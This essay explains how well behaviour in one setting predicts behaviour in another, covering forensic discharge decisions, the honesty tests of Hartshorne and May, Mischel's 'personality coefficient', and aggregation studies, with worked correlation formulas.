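# Does behaviour in one setting predict behaviour in another? Cross-situational consistency and its limits for forecasting

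## What it means to say that behaviour in one setting predicts behaviour in another

Many forecasts about people use behaviour in one setting to predict behaviour in another. A ward team in a secure psychiatric hospital makes such a forecast when it decides whether a patient can leave. The staff have watched him for several years on a locked ward, where he has taken his medication, kept out of fights and stopped threatening people. They must use this to predict what he will do in a rented flat, with neighbours, a bar on the corner and nobody checking on him at night. Good conduct on the ward seems to count in these decisions. *Identifying factors associated with the discharge of male State patients* reports that an absence of verbal and physical aggression was associated with discharge at Weskoppies Hospital in South Africa.

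A transfer forecast is a prediction of behaviour in one setting from behaviour in another. Employers make such forecasts from work tests, and developers of language models make them from test results. How accurate they can be depends on how far individuals keep their rank relative to one another when the setting changes, which psychologists call cross-situational consistency. The best-known claim about it is that correlations between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a personality textbook, traces this claim chiefly to a 1968 book by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who had decades of disappointing results to draw on. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that psychologists by then widely accepted that the average correlations are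 "typically low but nonzero", but still disagreed about what this means.

Research on violence describes a similar ceiling, with a slightly different meaning. Monahan's late-1970s review, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, cites an earlier survey of research on military performance whose author described a "sound barrier" at about 0.40. Monahan added that research on violence had not broken it. That barrier concerns how well a person's characteristics, such as age, record and test scores, predict an outcome. The correlation between conduct on the ward and conduct in the street is a different quantity and may have a different limit.

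### What a correlation measures

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. In an invented example, a hospital counts the aggressive incidents of five patients during their last year on the ward and again during their first year outside.

| Patient | Incidents on the ward | Incidents outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Each column averages 3. Patient A was 2 below the average on the ward and 1 above it outside, and multiplying these gives −2. The products for the other four are 2, 0, 0 and 4, so the total is 4. The correlation is this total divided by 10, the largest total that two columns with this much spread could produce, so it is 0.4.

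The correlation would have been 1 if the patients had ranked in the same order outside as on the ward, with the gaps between them in proportion. If it were 0, a straight-line forecast from the ward figures would do no better than guessing the average for everyone. A negative correlation would mean that patients who were quieter on the ward tended to be more violent outside.

The table illustrates how much patients' rankings can change between settings when the correlation is 0.4. The most aggressive patient on the ward is also the most aggressive outside, but the least aggressive on the ward is the second most aggressive outside, so a team that released only the best-behaved patient would have chosen badly.

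### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one measure (the average squared distance from its mean) that a straight-line forecast from the other accounts for. If the correlation between behaviour on the ward and behaviour outside is 0.4, ward behaviour accounts for 16% of the variance in behaviour outside.

If the correlation between behaviour on the ward and behaviour outside is r = 0.4, the best forecast for a patient is closer to the average than his ward record. If he is two standard deviations worse than the average patient on the ward, the team should expect him to be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 standard deviations worse than average outside. The standard deviation of the forecast error is √(1 − r²) times what it would be if the team ignored the ward record and forecast the average for everybody. For r = 0.4 this factor is 0.917, so using the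 ward record reduces the typical error by only about 8%. Halving the error would take a correlation of about 0.87.

Another way to put it is to ask how often someone in the worse half of the group in one setting is also in the worse half in the other. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, in its two-variable form), the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.4 that is about 63%, against 50% for a coin toss. The assumption matters here. Violent incidents do not follow a bell curve, since most people have none in a given year, and the formula suits traits like talkativeness much better.

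For the same correlation of 0.4, the W. W. Norton chapter gives a higher rate of correct predictions, 70%, compared with 50% by chance. It uses the Binomial Effect Size Display, which adds half the correlation (20 percentage points) to 50%. This is correct if 0.4 is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables that each divide the group evenly. If 0.4 is the correlation between two continuous scores, and each is then split at the median, the correct figure is 63% because splitting the scores loses information.

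David Funder also argues in the chapter that 0.4 is not small by the standards of psychology. He and Daniel Ozer had earlier converted the results of three classic lines of research on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, into correlations, which ranged from about 0.36 to 0.42. A later review of social psychology experiments found a typical effect of 0.21. These comparisons are a good reply to anyone who says that situations matter and persons do not, but they don't make the ward team's forecast any less uncertain.

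### Screening for something rare

The team's real question is about a minority of patients, so the figures for halves of a group are not much use to it. The share of a group who will show the behaviour, before anything is known about the individuals, is the base rate. Take 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, and let the staff flag the 100 with the worst ward scores. With r = 0.4 and normally distributed scores, the results look like this:

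| | Violent outside | Not violent outside | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 73 | 827 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About 27 of the 100 flagged patients will be violent, compared with 10 in 100 patients chosen at random. The ward scores therefore help by identifying a group with nearly three times the average risk. But the other 73 flagged patients will not be violent, and 73 patients who were not flagged will be. Predicting that none of the 1,000 patients will be violent would be correct for 900 of them, compared with 854 using the screen.

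That last comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. Monahan noted that patients wrongly judged dangerous languish in institutions, while other people become the victims of patients wrongly judged safe. The correlation cannot determine how to weigh these harms, and Monahan left that decision to politics.

In the example, violence means being in the top tenth of an underlying scale, and 0.4 is the correlation between that scale and the ward score. If 0.4 were instead the correlation between being flagged and being violent, each recorded as yes or no, 46 of the 100 flagged patients would have been violent. Published studies report both kinds of correlation, so it helps to check which kind a study uses before drawing conclusions from it.

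A base rate of 10% is realistic for the first two years after release. *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* followed 2,248 patients who left hospital between 1992 and 2013, of whom 6.9% committed a violent offence within 12 months and 10.9% within 24. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* estimates that about 12% are reconvicted within two years. The figure is higher over longer periods. *Mortality, Rehospitalisation and Violent Crime in Forensic Psychiatric Patients Discharged from Hospital* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2016) followed all 6,520 patients discharged from Swedish forensic hospitals between 1973 and 2009, for a mean of 15.6 years, and found that 40% offended violently.

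If the correlation stays at 0.4, which it might not over 15 years, and the worst tenth are flagged again, but the follow-up lasts until 40% of the group have offended, about 68 of every 100 flagged patients will have been violent. The ward scores are no more informative than before. A percentage of correct alarms therefore means little without the base rate and the length of the follow-up.

*Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* quotes Shah, who warned that in a group with a base rate of 10%, the forecast for an individual should stay very close to 10% when the evidence about that person is unreliable. The table, which has the same base rate, supports this advice. Being flagged raises a patient's risk from 10% to 27%, and not being flagged lowers it to 8%.

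### Rank order and level

A correlation compares individuals with one another, so it doesn't show whether the group as a whole behaves better or worse in the new setting. Suppose five patients have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 aggressive incidents on the ward and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 outside. The correlation is exactly 1, even though every patient is more aggressive outside and the best-behaved one has six times as many incidents there.

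In the W. W. Norton chapter's example, almost everybody talks more at a party than in the queue at a motor vehicle office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. Personality psychologists claim this relative consistency and have never claimed that people act the same everywhere. Mischel and Shoda express each child's behaviour as a distance above or below the norm for that situation, which removes any difference in level between situations before the analysis begins.

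For a release decision, a patient's level of risk matters at least as much as his rank among other patients. A team that knows only that he is calmer than most others on the ward doesn't know whether he is safe to release, because "calmer than most" could mean a 2% risk or a 30% risk, depending on how former patients as a group fare outside. That information has to come from following up earlier patients in the setting he is going to, not from more observation on the ward.

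### The same setting later, and a different setting

A patient who was quiet in March and is still quiet in September, on the same ward with the same staff, shows temporal stability, meaning that he keeps his rank relative to other patients when the same situation recurs. Three more years of quiet conduct there would make it more certain that he is quiet on the ward, but people can easily mistake this for evidence of how he would behave in his flat or in a bar.

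Diener and Larsen, in *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, measured stability over time and consistency across situations separately. They had 42 people report their feelings on 3,512 occasions sampled at random from their daily lives. Single reports were seldom highly consistent, but people's average levels were both stable and consistent, though averaging itself affects correlations. The more stable responses also tended to be more consistent. These were reports of feelings, and the situations in participants' daily lives were far more alike than a locked ward and a flat.

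*Rotter and Mischel*, a textbook chapter from Bay Path University, reports Mischel's view that past behaviour is a usable guide when the environment has not changed much. Discharge from a secure hospital is about as large a change as most people ever go through, and patients are discharged to very different environments. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* notes that an offender who goes to live with grandparents on a farm may be a much smaller risk than one with the same record who moves in with alcoholic friends in an inner city. Even if a team knows that a man turns violent when someone challenges his masculinity, it still needs to forecast whether anyone will.

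### Why a correlation can be low when people are consistent

The correlation between people's behaviour in two settings could be low even if their characters were perfectly constant, because of the measurements, the sample or the settings. A low correlation therefore does not by itself show that character changes with surroundings.

**Unreliable measures.** The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not random error. Random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero, by an amount that a standard formula gives:

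r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

rel_x and rel_y are the reliabilities of the two measures. In *Reliability and Validity of Predictions* (1984), two coders rated patients' future dangerousness to others on a 7-point scale, and their ratings agreed at 0.72, a realistic reliability for a clinical judgment. Records of what happens after release are probably less reliable. Monahan cites a survey of eight American cities in which victims had reported only 40 to 50% of violent crimes to the police, and a national figure that 27% of reported robberies led to someone being charged. If we guess that the record's reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would be observed as 0.6 × √(0.72 × 0.5) = 0.36, and even a true correlation of 1 would be observed as only 0.6.

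The formula can be run backwards to correct an observed correlation of 0.36 for error in both the ward scores and the crime records, which gives 0.6. That may be fair for a question about human nature. For a forecast, it is legitimate to correct only for the poor crime records, because they hide some violence that the ward scores did predict. This raises the correlation to 0.51. Error in the ward scores should not be corrected for, because the team has to make its forecasts from those scores, errors included.

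The formula also assumes that the errors are random and unrelated, and in this field they often aren't. Monahan notes that the police sometimes take a violent former patient back to hospital when they would have arrested anyone else, so arrest records systematically undercount former patients' violence. If the same nurse rates a patient in both settings and dislikes him, the shared error pushes the correlation up.

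Correlations shrink when the people in a study differ little from one another, a problem called range restriction. It is almost built into research on released patients, because staff release the patients who behaved well, and only those who leave can show how they behave outside. Monahan makes the same complaint about predictions of violence in general, since institutions usually lock up the people they expect to be violent and nobody finds out whether the predictions were right.

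The size of the effect depends on u, the standard deviation of ward scores among those released divided by the standard deviation among all patients:

r_restricted = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the correlation among all patients would be 0.4 and selection halves the spread of ward scores (u = 0.5), researchers who follow up the released patients will find a correlation of about 0.21. This assumes a straight-line relation, the same scatter around the line at all ward scores, and release decisions that depend only on the ward score. A hospital would be making a mistake if it concluded from the 0.21 that ward behaviour hardly matters and began to release patients without regard to it.

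Some settings push everyone towards the same behaviour. Cautious and reckless drivers both stop at a red light, so watching them there does little to tell them apart. Watching them at a yellow light is much more informative. Psychologists call the degree to which a setting pushes people towards the same behaviour its situational strength. This differs from range restriction because the people in a strong situation may vary widely, but the setting keeps their differences from showing.

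A locked ward is a strong situation by design. It has no alcohol and few possible weapons, and staff step in before an argument becomes a fight. The few differences in behaviour that remain between patients are also harder to measure reliably. Suppose that in an ordinary setting the real differences between patients have a variance of 4 and random error adds 1, for a reliability of 0.8. If the ward's rules reduce the variance of the real differences to 1 and the error stays the same, reliability drops to 0.5, which further lowers the observed correlation, as the attenuation formula shows.

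No statistical correction can solve this problem for the team, because the ward record never contained the information. Staff can instead observe the patient somewhere less controlled. At Weskoppies Hospital, several successful leaves of absence were among the factors associated with discharge. A weekend at home is much closer to the setting the forecast is about, although the patient presumably knows that staff will ask how it went.

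## Honesty tests in schools and the claim that correlations stop at 0.3 or 0.4

People who know that someone is checking on them, like the patient on weekend leave, may behave better than usual. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, tried to avoid this problem by giving American schoolchildren chances to cheat, steal and lie when the children thought nobody could find out. They published the results in 1928 as *Studies in Deceit*. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, dates the long dispute over consistency to this study and the psychologist Gordon Allport's criticism of it in 1937.

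Fairchild (2006), a doctoral thesis on the project, reports that 10,865 pupils took part in the main studies of deceit, with an average of four hours of testing each. They came from 23 groups, among them an orphanage, several private schools, a suburb with both very rich and very poor families, and a crowded city school whose pupils were mostly from recently arrived Russian Jewish families. The results mattered to schools because, by the end of the decade, most American school systems required pupils to take part in some form of character education. These programmes generally assumed that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would be honest elsewhere, which is a forecast from one setting to others.

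### How the tests caught the children

In one test of cheating, pupils did an ordinary school exercise. The researchers collected the papers and secretly copied the answers. At the next session, they returned the papers with an answer key and had each pupil mark his own. They then compared the papers with the copies to see which answers the pupils had changed.

In another test, the children had to shut their eyes and put pencil marks inside small circles on a sheet of paper. Hartshorne and May knew from supervised trials how well anybody could do this without looking, so a child who did far better had almost certainly peeped.

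To test for stealing, the researchers gave each pupil a box of puzzles that also held a dime, which seemed to belong to a puzzle the class wasn't using. The pupils put the boxes back in a pile at the end, apparently anonymously, but the researchers knew which box each child had used. Other tests gave children a chance to take money at a party or during a game. One test of lying was a questionnaire that asked the pupils whether they had cheated on earlier work, when the researchers already knew the answer for many of them.

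Each of these tests is a clever but crude measure of a child's honesty. A pupil who knows all the answers has no reason to change any, and one who peeks when his eyes should be shut but still does badly looks honest. Such accidents differ from one test to the next, which lowers the correlations between them.

### Low correlations and what Hartshorne and May made of them

Krahe reports correlations ranging from −0.003 to 0.312 between different measures of deceit. Later writers usually give the average correlation between two single tests as about 0.23. At 0.23, one test accounts for about 5% of the variance in another. If the scores followed a bell curve, a child in the more dishonest half of the group on one test would have a 57% chance of being in the more dishonest half on another.

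Hartshorne and May concluded that children have no general trait of honesty that shows in every situation. They argued that whether a child deceives depends mainly on the situation, and that anyone who wants to predict deceit should study what in a situation encourages it. They also reported that the correlations fell as they made the situations less alike. This fits a theory May had presented at a conference in Chicago two months before the book appeared, that habits transfer only to situations that share elements with the ones where the child learned them. According to Fairchild, educators were already divided over this theory, and Edward Thorndike, who directed the division that housed the project, sided with May. Hartshorne and May were therefore not neutral about what the correlations meant, which is a good reason to examine the correlations separately from the conclusion.

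The correlations are low partly because the tests were unreliable. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, which is only a guess, correcting for attenuation would raise a correlation of 0.23 to 0.46. Seymour Epstein later used similar reasoning to answer critics of traits in general, averaging behaviour over many occasions so that the errors cancel.

Range restriction is a less likely explanation for the low correlations. Hartshorne and May left out delinquents, which removed some of the most dishonest children, but their sample was otherwise very mixed. Krahe says they computed the correlations across the whole sample. If schools differed in how much their pupils cheated, pooling them would have raised the correlations.

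Allport objected that Hartshorne and May had decided that lying and stealing were signs of one trait without asking whether this was so for each child. In Krahe's illustration, a child lies because he is afraid of punishment but doesn't steal from a classmate because he has plenty of pocket money. If he does this reliably, it would be odd to call him inconsistent. Allport added that a correlation for a whole sample cannot show whether any particular child was consistent. Krahe gives the example of a group of four in which two people change so much between situations that the rank order is scrambled and the correlation is low, even though the other two hardly change.

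Both points are sound criticisms of a theory of character, but they are less useful for forecasting. A teacher who catches a boy copying answers doesn't know whether he copied out of fear, ambition or habit, so she can't tell which other situations are alike for him. If she goes by the copying alone, the low correlation limits how accurately she can forecast whether he would steal from the school cash box. Allport advised studying individuals one at a time, which would take her much longer but might well improve the forecast.

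### A general factor in the same numbers

Other psychologists asked whether the low correlations nevertheless had something in common. Maller, in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, applied a method of Charles Spearman's to correlations between measures of character. If one common factor explains all the correlations among four tests, then

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

so a researcher can compute the difference between the two products and see whether it is close to zero. Roger Burton went back to the honesty data in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963) and found a modest general factor. On his reading, children do differ somewhat in a general readiness to deceive, although this explains only part of what they do in any one test.

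The same study can support both the conclusion that honesty is specific and the conclusion that it is partly general, because low positive correlations produce a modest general factor. Suppose that six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23. The first principal component, the single weighted sum that captures the most variance, then accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.23)/6, or 36%, of the total. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for 17%. Burton and the original authors disagreed much less about the numbers than about which part of them to emphasise.

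The general factor matters for forecasting because it makes averaging over many tests useful. If honesty on one test were unrelated to honesty on another, a hundred tests would predict the next one no better than a single test does. With a weak general factor, a long record predicts better than a short one, though a single act of cheating is still weak evidence.

### Boys at camp and students who come late

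Two smaller studies gave similar results with other behaviour. Theodore Newcomb (1929) had counsellors at a summer camp keep daily records of 51 boys with behaviour problems. Behaviours meant to express the same trait, such as different signs of extraversion, had an average correlation of about 0.14. The correlations were much higher when the counsellors rated the boys from memory, probably because they had formed an overall impression of each boy and filled in the details to match.

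George Dudycha (1936) studied punctuality, which a clock can measure. He recorded when more than 300 college students arrived at early classes, meals, appointments, religious services and entertainments. The average correlation between punctuality at one kind of occasion and at another was about 0.19. It is hard to blame this low figure on observers' impressions or on doubt about what the behaviour means. But chance still affects when a student arrives on any given day, and a student may live next door to one event and across campus from another.

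The average correlations from the three projects, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.19, are close together considering how different the behaviours were. All are well below 0.4, so 0.4 is too high an estimate of the typical correlation between two single pieces of behaviour.

### What Mischel's coefficient measured

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) considered these studies alongside a large body of research on personality tests. Mischel concluded that there was very little evidence for consistency in personality, except, as Krahe notes, in certain areas of intellectual functioning. The dispute that followed was about whether people behave consistently when the situation changes. Nobody involved, including Mischel, seriously contested that personality is stable over time. Krahe cites studies in which self-ratings and observers' ratings of personality correlated at 0.70 or above over intervals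 of up to thirty years.

Mischel's book is best remembered for the phrase "personality coefficient". Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage that introduced it. The phrase referred to the correlation of between 0.20 and 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found when they related a personality dimension "inferred from a questionnaire" to almost anything measured in another way, such as an observed act. The honesty tests instead relate one act to another.

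People have often treated the two kinds of correlation as one. The W. W. Norton chapter applies the same limit to both in a single sentence. Soon after quoting the definition, Funder describes it as a limit on correlations among measures that are not questionnaires, which doesn't quite match the quoted passage. He also notes that Mischel remarked on how little evidence there was to test his claim.

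The difference matters because the two kinds of correlation should not be equal even in theory. If two acts are related only because one trait influences both, and each correlates with that trait at 0.4, they correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. By the same reasoning, two acts that correlate at 0.23, like the honesty tests, would each correlate with the trait behind them at √0.23, or about 0.48. A perfect measure of honesty would therefore predict a child's conduct in the next test about twice as well as one earlier test does. Real questionnaires are far from perfect, which helps to explain why their correlations were no higher than 0.20 to 0.30.

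Funder credits the later figure of 0.40 to the social psychologist Richard Nisbett, writing in 1980. Nisbett and Lee Ross took the argument further in a 1991 book, treating the everyday belief that personality matters a great deal as a basic mistake in explaining behaviour, the "fundamental attribution error".

These figures summarised what researchers had found so far with the measures they had, and were not theoretical limits. Funder cites a later argument, by Ahadi and Diener (1989), that about 0.4 is the most anyone could expect if behaviour has several causes. In a simplified case, where an act depends equally on six independent causes, each cause correlates with the act at 1/√6, or 0.41, even with perfect measurement. With four causes the figure is 0.5, and with two it is 0.71. The ceiling therefore depends on how many causes a behaviour has and how unequal they are, and there is no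 reason to expect the same number for punctuality, theft and violence.

### Are situations any stronger?

The low correlations do not show that situations control behaviour, although many psychologists drew that conclusion because personality seemed not to. The part of behaviour that a personality test fails to predict includes measurement error, luck and every trait the test left out, as well as the effects of the situation. To find out how strong those effects are, researchers have to measure them directly.

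Funder and Ozer did this in 1983 for the classic experiments mentioned earlier. In one of them, students at Princeton Theological Seminary had to walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, who was working for the experimenters. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter by the philosopher John Doris, reports that 63% of the students with time to spare offered help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late.

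These percentages look dramatic. When two groups are of equal size, the conversion to a correlation is

r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who helped in each group and p is their average. A difference of 20 percentage points around an average of 50% gives a correlation of 0.2. The results that Funder and Ozer obtained for the seminary experiment and the other classics were these, leaving out the signs:

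| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for stating an opinion | Change of attitude | 0.36 |
| Hurry | Helping a man in distress | 0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping in an emergency | 0.38 |
| Isolation of the victim (Milgram) | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure (Milgram) | Obedience | 0.36 |

In Milgram's experiments, an authority figure told ordinary people to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. Almost everyone who hears of these studies concludes that situations strongly affect behaviour. Yet the correlations between the situation and obedience are about the same size as the one critics had offered as proof that personality affects behaviour only weakly.

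One weakness of the comparison is that a situation's correlation depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the conditions. If only the least and most hurried seminarians are compared, in groups of equal size, the formula gives 0.55 for hurry instead of 0.39. A smaller difference in hurry would have given a lower correlation. Correlations for personality, by contrast, usually reflect the differences that already exist among the participants. Nobody knows how the conditions in Milgram's laboratory compare with the range of pressures that people meet in an ordinary year, so the table can't show whether persons or situations matter more in daily life.

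The broader evidence does not support the idea that situations have much stronger effects. The typical effect of 0.21 mentioned earlier comes from Richard, Bond and Stokes-Zoota's (2003) review of a huge number of social psychology experiments. According to a chapter published by W. W. Norton, the standard deviation was 0.15, so about two-thirds of the effects lay between 0.06 and 0.36, and a correlation of 0.4 would be on the high side. The same chapter notes that the correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average daily temperature is −0.34, although altitude clearly affects temperature.

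Funder and Ozer's comparison also removes most of the support for treating the fundamental attribution error as a general rule. Funder argues from everyday experience that if people always underestimated the effect of situations, they would keep being surprised at how easily small changes in circumstances alter what others do. He observes that parents, teachers and governments are more often surprised that their efforts had so little effect.

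Forecasts about individuals are still poor, though they may improve a little if the forecaster uses both personality and situation. If each correlates with behaviour at 0.4, and the two are independent and their effects add up, together they explain 32% of the variance. Using both then reduces the typical forecast error by about 18%, compared with 8% for the personality score alone. If the situational effect is only 0.21, the average in the 2003 review, using both reduces the error by 11%. The forecaster can make these gains only by knowing what situation the person will be in.

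### The philosophers' version

Some philosophers drew a more radical conclusion from the same research. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no character traits of the kind people ordinarily believe in, and Doris argued that broad, robust traits such as compassion are at best rare. *Moral Character, Moral Behavior* relies heavily on cases where something trivial made a large difference. In a 1972 experiment by Isen and Levin, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. That is a correlation of about 0.85, far above any in Funder and Ozer's table, but it comes from only 41 people. Blevins and Murphy repeated the experiment in 1974 and found no such effect. Some defenders of traditional ethics reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare, and Doris answers that picking up papers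 takes very little virtue. Others, including Rachana Kamtekar, object that virtue concerns how people weigh reasons, so the hurried seminarian may have been trying to keep a promise to the person waiting for him. Doris doubts that this obligation weighed much, since the students had only just met the experimenter and were earning $2.50. A more damaging objection is that these experiments mostly observed each person once, in one condition. They show that the average level of helping can change a great deal with the situation, but not whether the people who helped most in one situation would also have helped most in another, which Hartshorne and May had at least measured.

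## Conscientiousness among college students and the effect of averaging

Some psychologists explained the low correlations by arguing that only some people are consistent, and that a correlation for a whole sample hides them. Others argued that a single act depends too much on chance to reveal anyone's habits, so researchers should average many acts before comparing people. In 1982 Walter Mischel and Philip Peake tested both ideas by studying conscientiousness among students at Carleton College in Minnesota.

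### People who call themselves consistent

Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen (1974) took up Allport's complaint about whole-sample correlations. They asked 64 Stanford students how friendly they were and how much their friendliness varied from one situation to another. At each level of self-rated friendliness, they separated students who said they varied little from those who said they varied a lot, so the two groups were about equal in average friendliness.

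Bem and Allen then collected ratings of each student's friendliness from the student, both parents and a friend, and observed the student in a group discussion and in a waiting room with a stranger. These measures correlated with one another at 0.57 on average among students who said they varied little, and at 0.27 among the others.

For conscientiousness, they sorted the students differently, by comparing how much each student's answers varied across the conscientiousness items of a questionnaire with how much the answers varied across the whole questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.45 for the less variable students and 0.09 for the more variable ones.

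If this sorting worked, a forecaster could make predictions about only the consistent people, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variance and one of 0.09 for less than 1%.

Sorting people by how consistent they say they are may not work, for several reasons. With 32 students in a group, a single correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.18, and the change of method between traits made a chance result more likely. Greaner and Penner (1982), in *The Reliability and Validity of Bem and Allen's Measure of Cross-Situational Consistency*, asked the same people questions like Bem and Allen's twice and found quite low agreement between the two sets of answers. Agreement was much higher for a scale of self-monitoring, which measures how far people adjust their behaviour to the people they are with. If people change their minds about how consistent they are, sorting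 them by their answers will obscure any real difference between the groups. That could explain some failures to replicate the original result, but it also makes one such answer a poor basis for deciding whose behaviour to forecast. William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg tried several ways of sorting people and reported in 1984 that they could not replicate the result.

A narrower version of the claim has held up better. Biesanz, West and Graziano describe substantial evidence that people's reports of their own consistency are related to how well others agree with them about their personality. But a student's mother and best friend may agree that he is conscientious even if he is less conscientious in the kitchen than in the library. Most of Bem and Allen's measures of friendliness were ratings, so their correlation of 0.57 partly reflects this sort of agreement and is not comparable with the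 0.23 between two honesty tests.

### Averaging over days

Seymour Epstein (1979) replied to Bem and Allen's paper "On Predicting Some of the People Some of the Time" with one on predicting "most of the people much of the time". In one of his studies, students recorded their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. In others he used observers' ratings and physical measures such as heart rate. He correlated measurements from one day with those from another, then correlated averages over more and more days. Correlations between single days were mostly below about 0.3, while those between averages over about two weeks were often 0.8 or higher.

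Psychologists call this averaging aggregation. Its effect on repeats of the same measure follows the Spearman-Brown formula:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two single observations, and R is the correlation between two averages of k observations each. If single days correlate at 0.25, averages of 14 days correlate at 0.82. Whenever r is above zero, R approaches 1 as k increases, so a high R by itself is not evidence of a strong trait, because it depends just as much on the number of observations averaged.

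Averaging may also help explain why observers' ratings usually look more consistent than acts do. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, point out that a rater has usually seen someone many times and so averages over those occasions without meaning to. They cite a 1978 study by Koretzky, Kohn and Jeger in which independent raters judged delinquents in different situations. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 for apathy and 0.52 for angry or defiant behaviour, compared with Dudycha's 0.19 for punctuality on single occasions. The counsellors who rated the boys at Newcomb's camp from memory may have done some of this averaging too.

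Epstein's results left open whether behaviour is consistent across different kinds of situation. The odd and even days of a student's month contain much the same lectures, meals and friends, so a high correlation between the two sets of days mostly shows temporal stability, which Mischel had never seriously disputed. Testing cross-situational consistency required averaging behaviour separately in each kind of situation and then comparing the averages.

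### Conscientious behaviour at Carleton

Mischel and Peake studied conscientiousness in 63 Carleton students, using 19 measures of behaviour that students at the college considered conscientious, such as attending class, keeping appointments on time, handing in assignments promptly and keeping a tidy room. They observed many of these behaviours repeatedly, so they could check whether a student who was late for one appointment was late for the next, and whether that student also had an untidy room.

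The average correlation was about 0.29 between repeats of the same behaviour and about 0.13 between different behaviours. The second figure is lower than Hartshorne and May had found for honesty and close to Newcomb's 0.14. A correlation of 0.13 means that one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variance in another. If the scores followed a bell curve, a student in the less punctual half of the group would have a 54% chance of being in the untidier half.

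Sorting the students by how consistent they said they were, as Bem and Allen had done, did not identify a group that behaved more consistently from one situation to another. Friends and parents did agree more closely about how conscientious the self-described consistent students were. These students also behaved more steadily over time in the ways that students considered most typical of conscientiousness.

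Mischel and Peake thought people believe so firmly in broad traits because they see the same behaviour recur and take it for consistency across situations. A student who always takes careful notes may reasonably think of herself as conscientious, and her friends may agree, even if she rarely returns library books on time. The explanation fits the Carleton results, but it rests on one small group at one college.

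### What averaging can do

The size of the gain from averaging depends on which observations go into the average. Suppose that every act has a variance of 1. Two acts by the same person in one setting correlate at r_w, and two acts in different settings correlate at r_c. The variance of an average of k acts in one setting is then

(1 + (k − 1) × r_w) / k

This shrinks as k grows, because accidents cancel out. The covariance between the averages in two settings stays at r_c, since every act in one setting has that covariance with every act in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two averages:

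R = k × r_c / (1 + (k − 1) × r_w)

As k grows, the correlation approaches r_c / r_w. With the Carleton figures (r_c = 0.13 and r_w = 0.29), it is 0.13 for one act in each setting, 0.30 for five, 0.36 for ten and 0.44 for a hundred, and it can never exceed 0.45.

The limit is below 1 because averaging removes noise but not habits specific to one setting. A student may be punctual for her chemistry class because she likes the lecturer. If researchers record her arrival at fifty chemistry classes instead of five, an occasional missed bus will affect the average less, but her liking for the lecturer will still affect every observation. They will know precisely how punctual she is for chemistry, but not whether she pays her rent on time.

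Observing people in many settings is more useful, because habits that belong to one setting then cancel out along with the accidents. If researchers record one act in each of 20 settings, and another in each of 20 different settings, the two averages correlate at

20 × 0.13 / (1 + 19 × 0.13) = 0.75

This sounds like a triumph for broad traits, but it applies only to a forecast of how conscientious someone will be on average over 20 new settings. For one act in one new setting, the correlation is much lower:

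0.13 / √((1 + 19 × 0.13) / 20) = 0.31

Even with an unlimited number of earlier settings it would only reach √0.13, or 0.36. Most practical forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. An employer or a ward team usually wants to know how someone will behave over many months in one new place. Using the Carleton figures again, the same reasoning gives these correlations:

| What the forecaster has observed | With one act in a new setting | With long-run behaviour in a new setting |
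| --- | --- | --- |
| One act | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 20 acts in one setting | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited acts in one setting | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| One act in each of 20 settings | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited different settings | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Twenty observations spread over 20 settings are better than any number in one setting. After the first 20 observations in a single setting, more there add almost nothing, so a forecaster with time for another 20 should make them elsewhere.

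These calculations assume that every pair of settings is equally different, which is never quite true. They also treat 0.13 as the correlation between two single acts, but Mischel and Peake had averaged repeated observations for many of their measures, so the correlation between single acts was probably lower. If it were 0.08, for example, the limit on the correlation between averages in two settings would fall from 0.45 to 0.28.

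### The argument over the Carleton figures

Epstein replied in 1983 that Mischel and Peake had averaged over occasions but not over situations. For a single conscientiousness score combining all 19 measures, with an average correlation of 0.13 between them, the formula gives a reliability of 0.74. By this standard the Carleton students differed quite dependably in how conscientious they were.

Mischel and Peake answered that averaging over situations sidesteps their question, which was why a student is careful in one place and careless in another. A combined score treats that difference as error.

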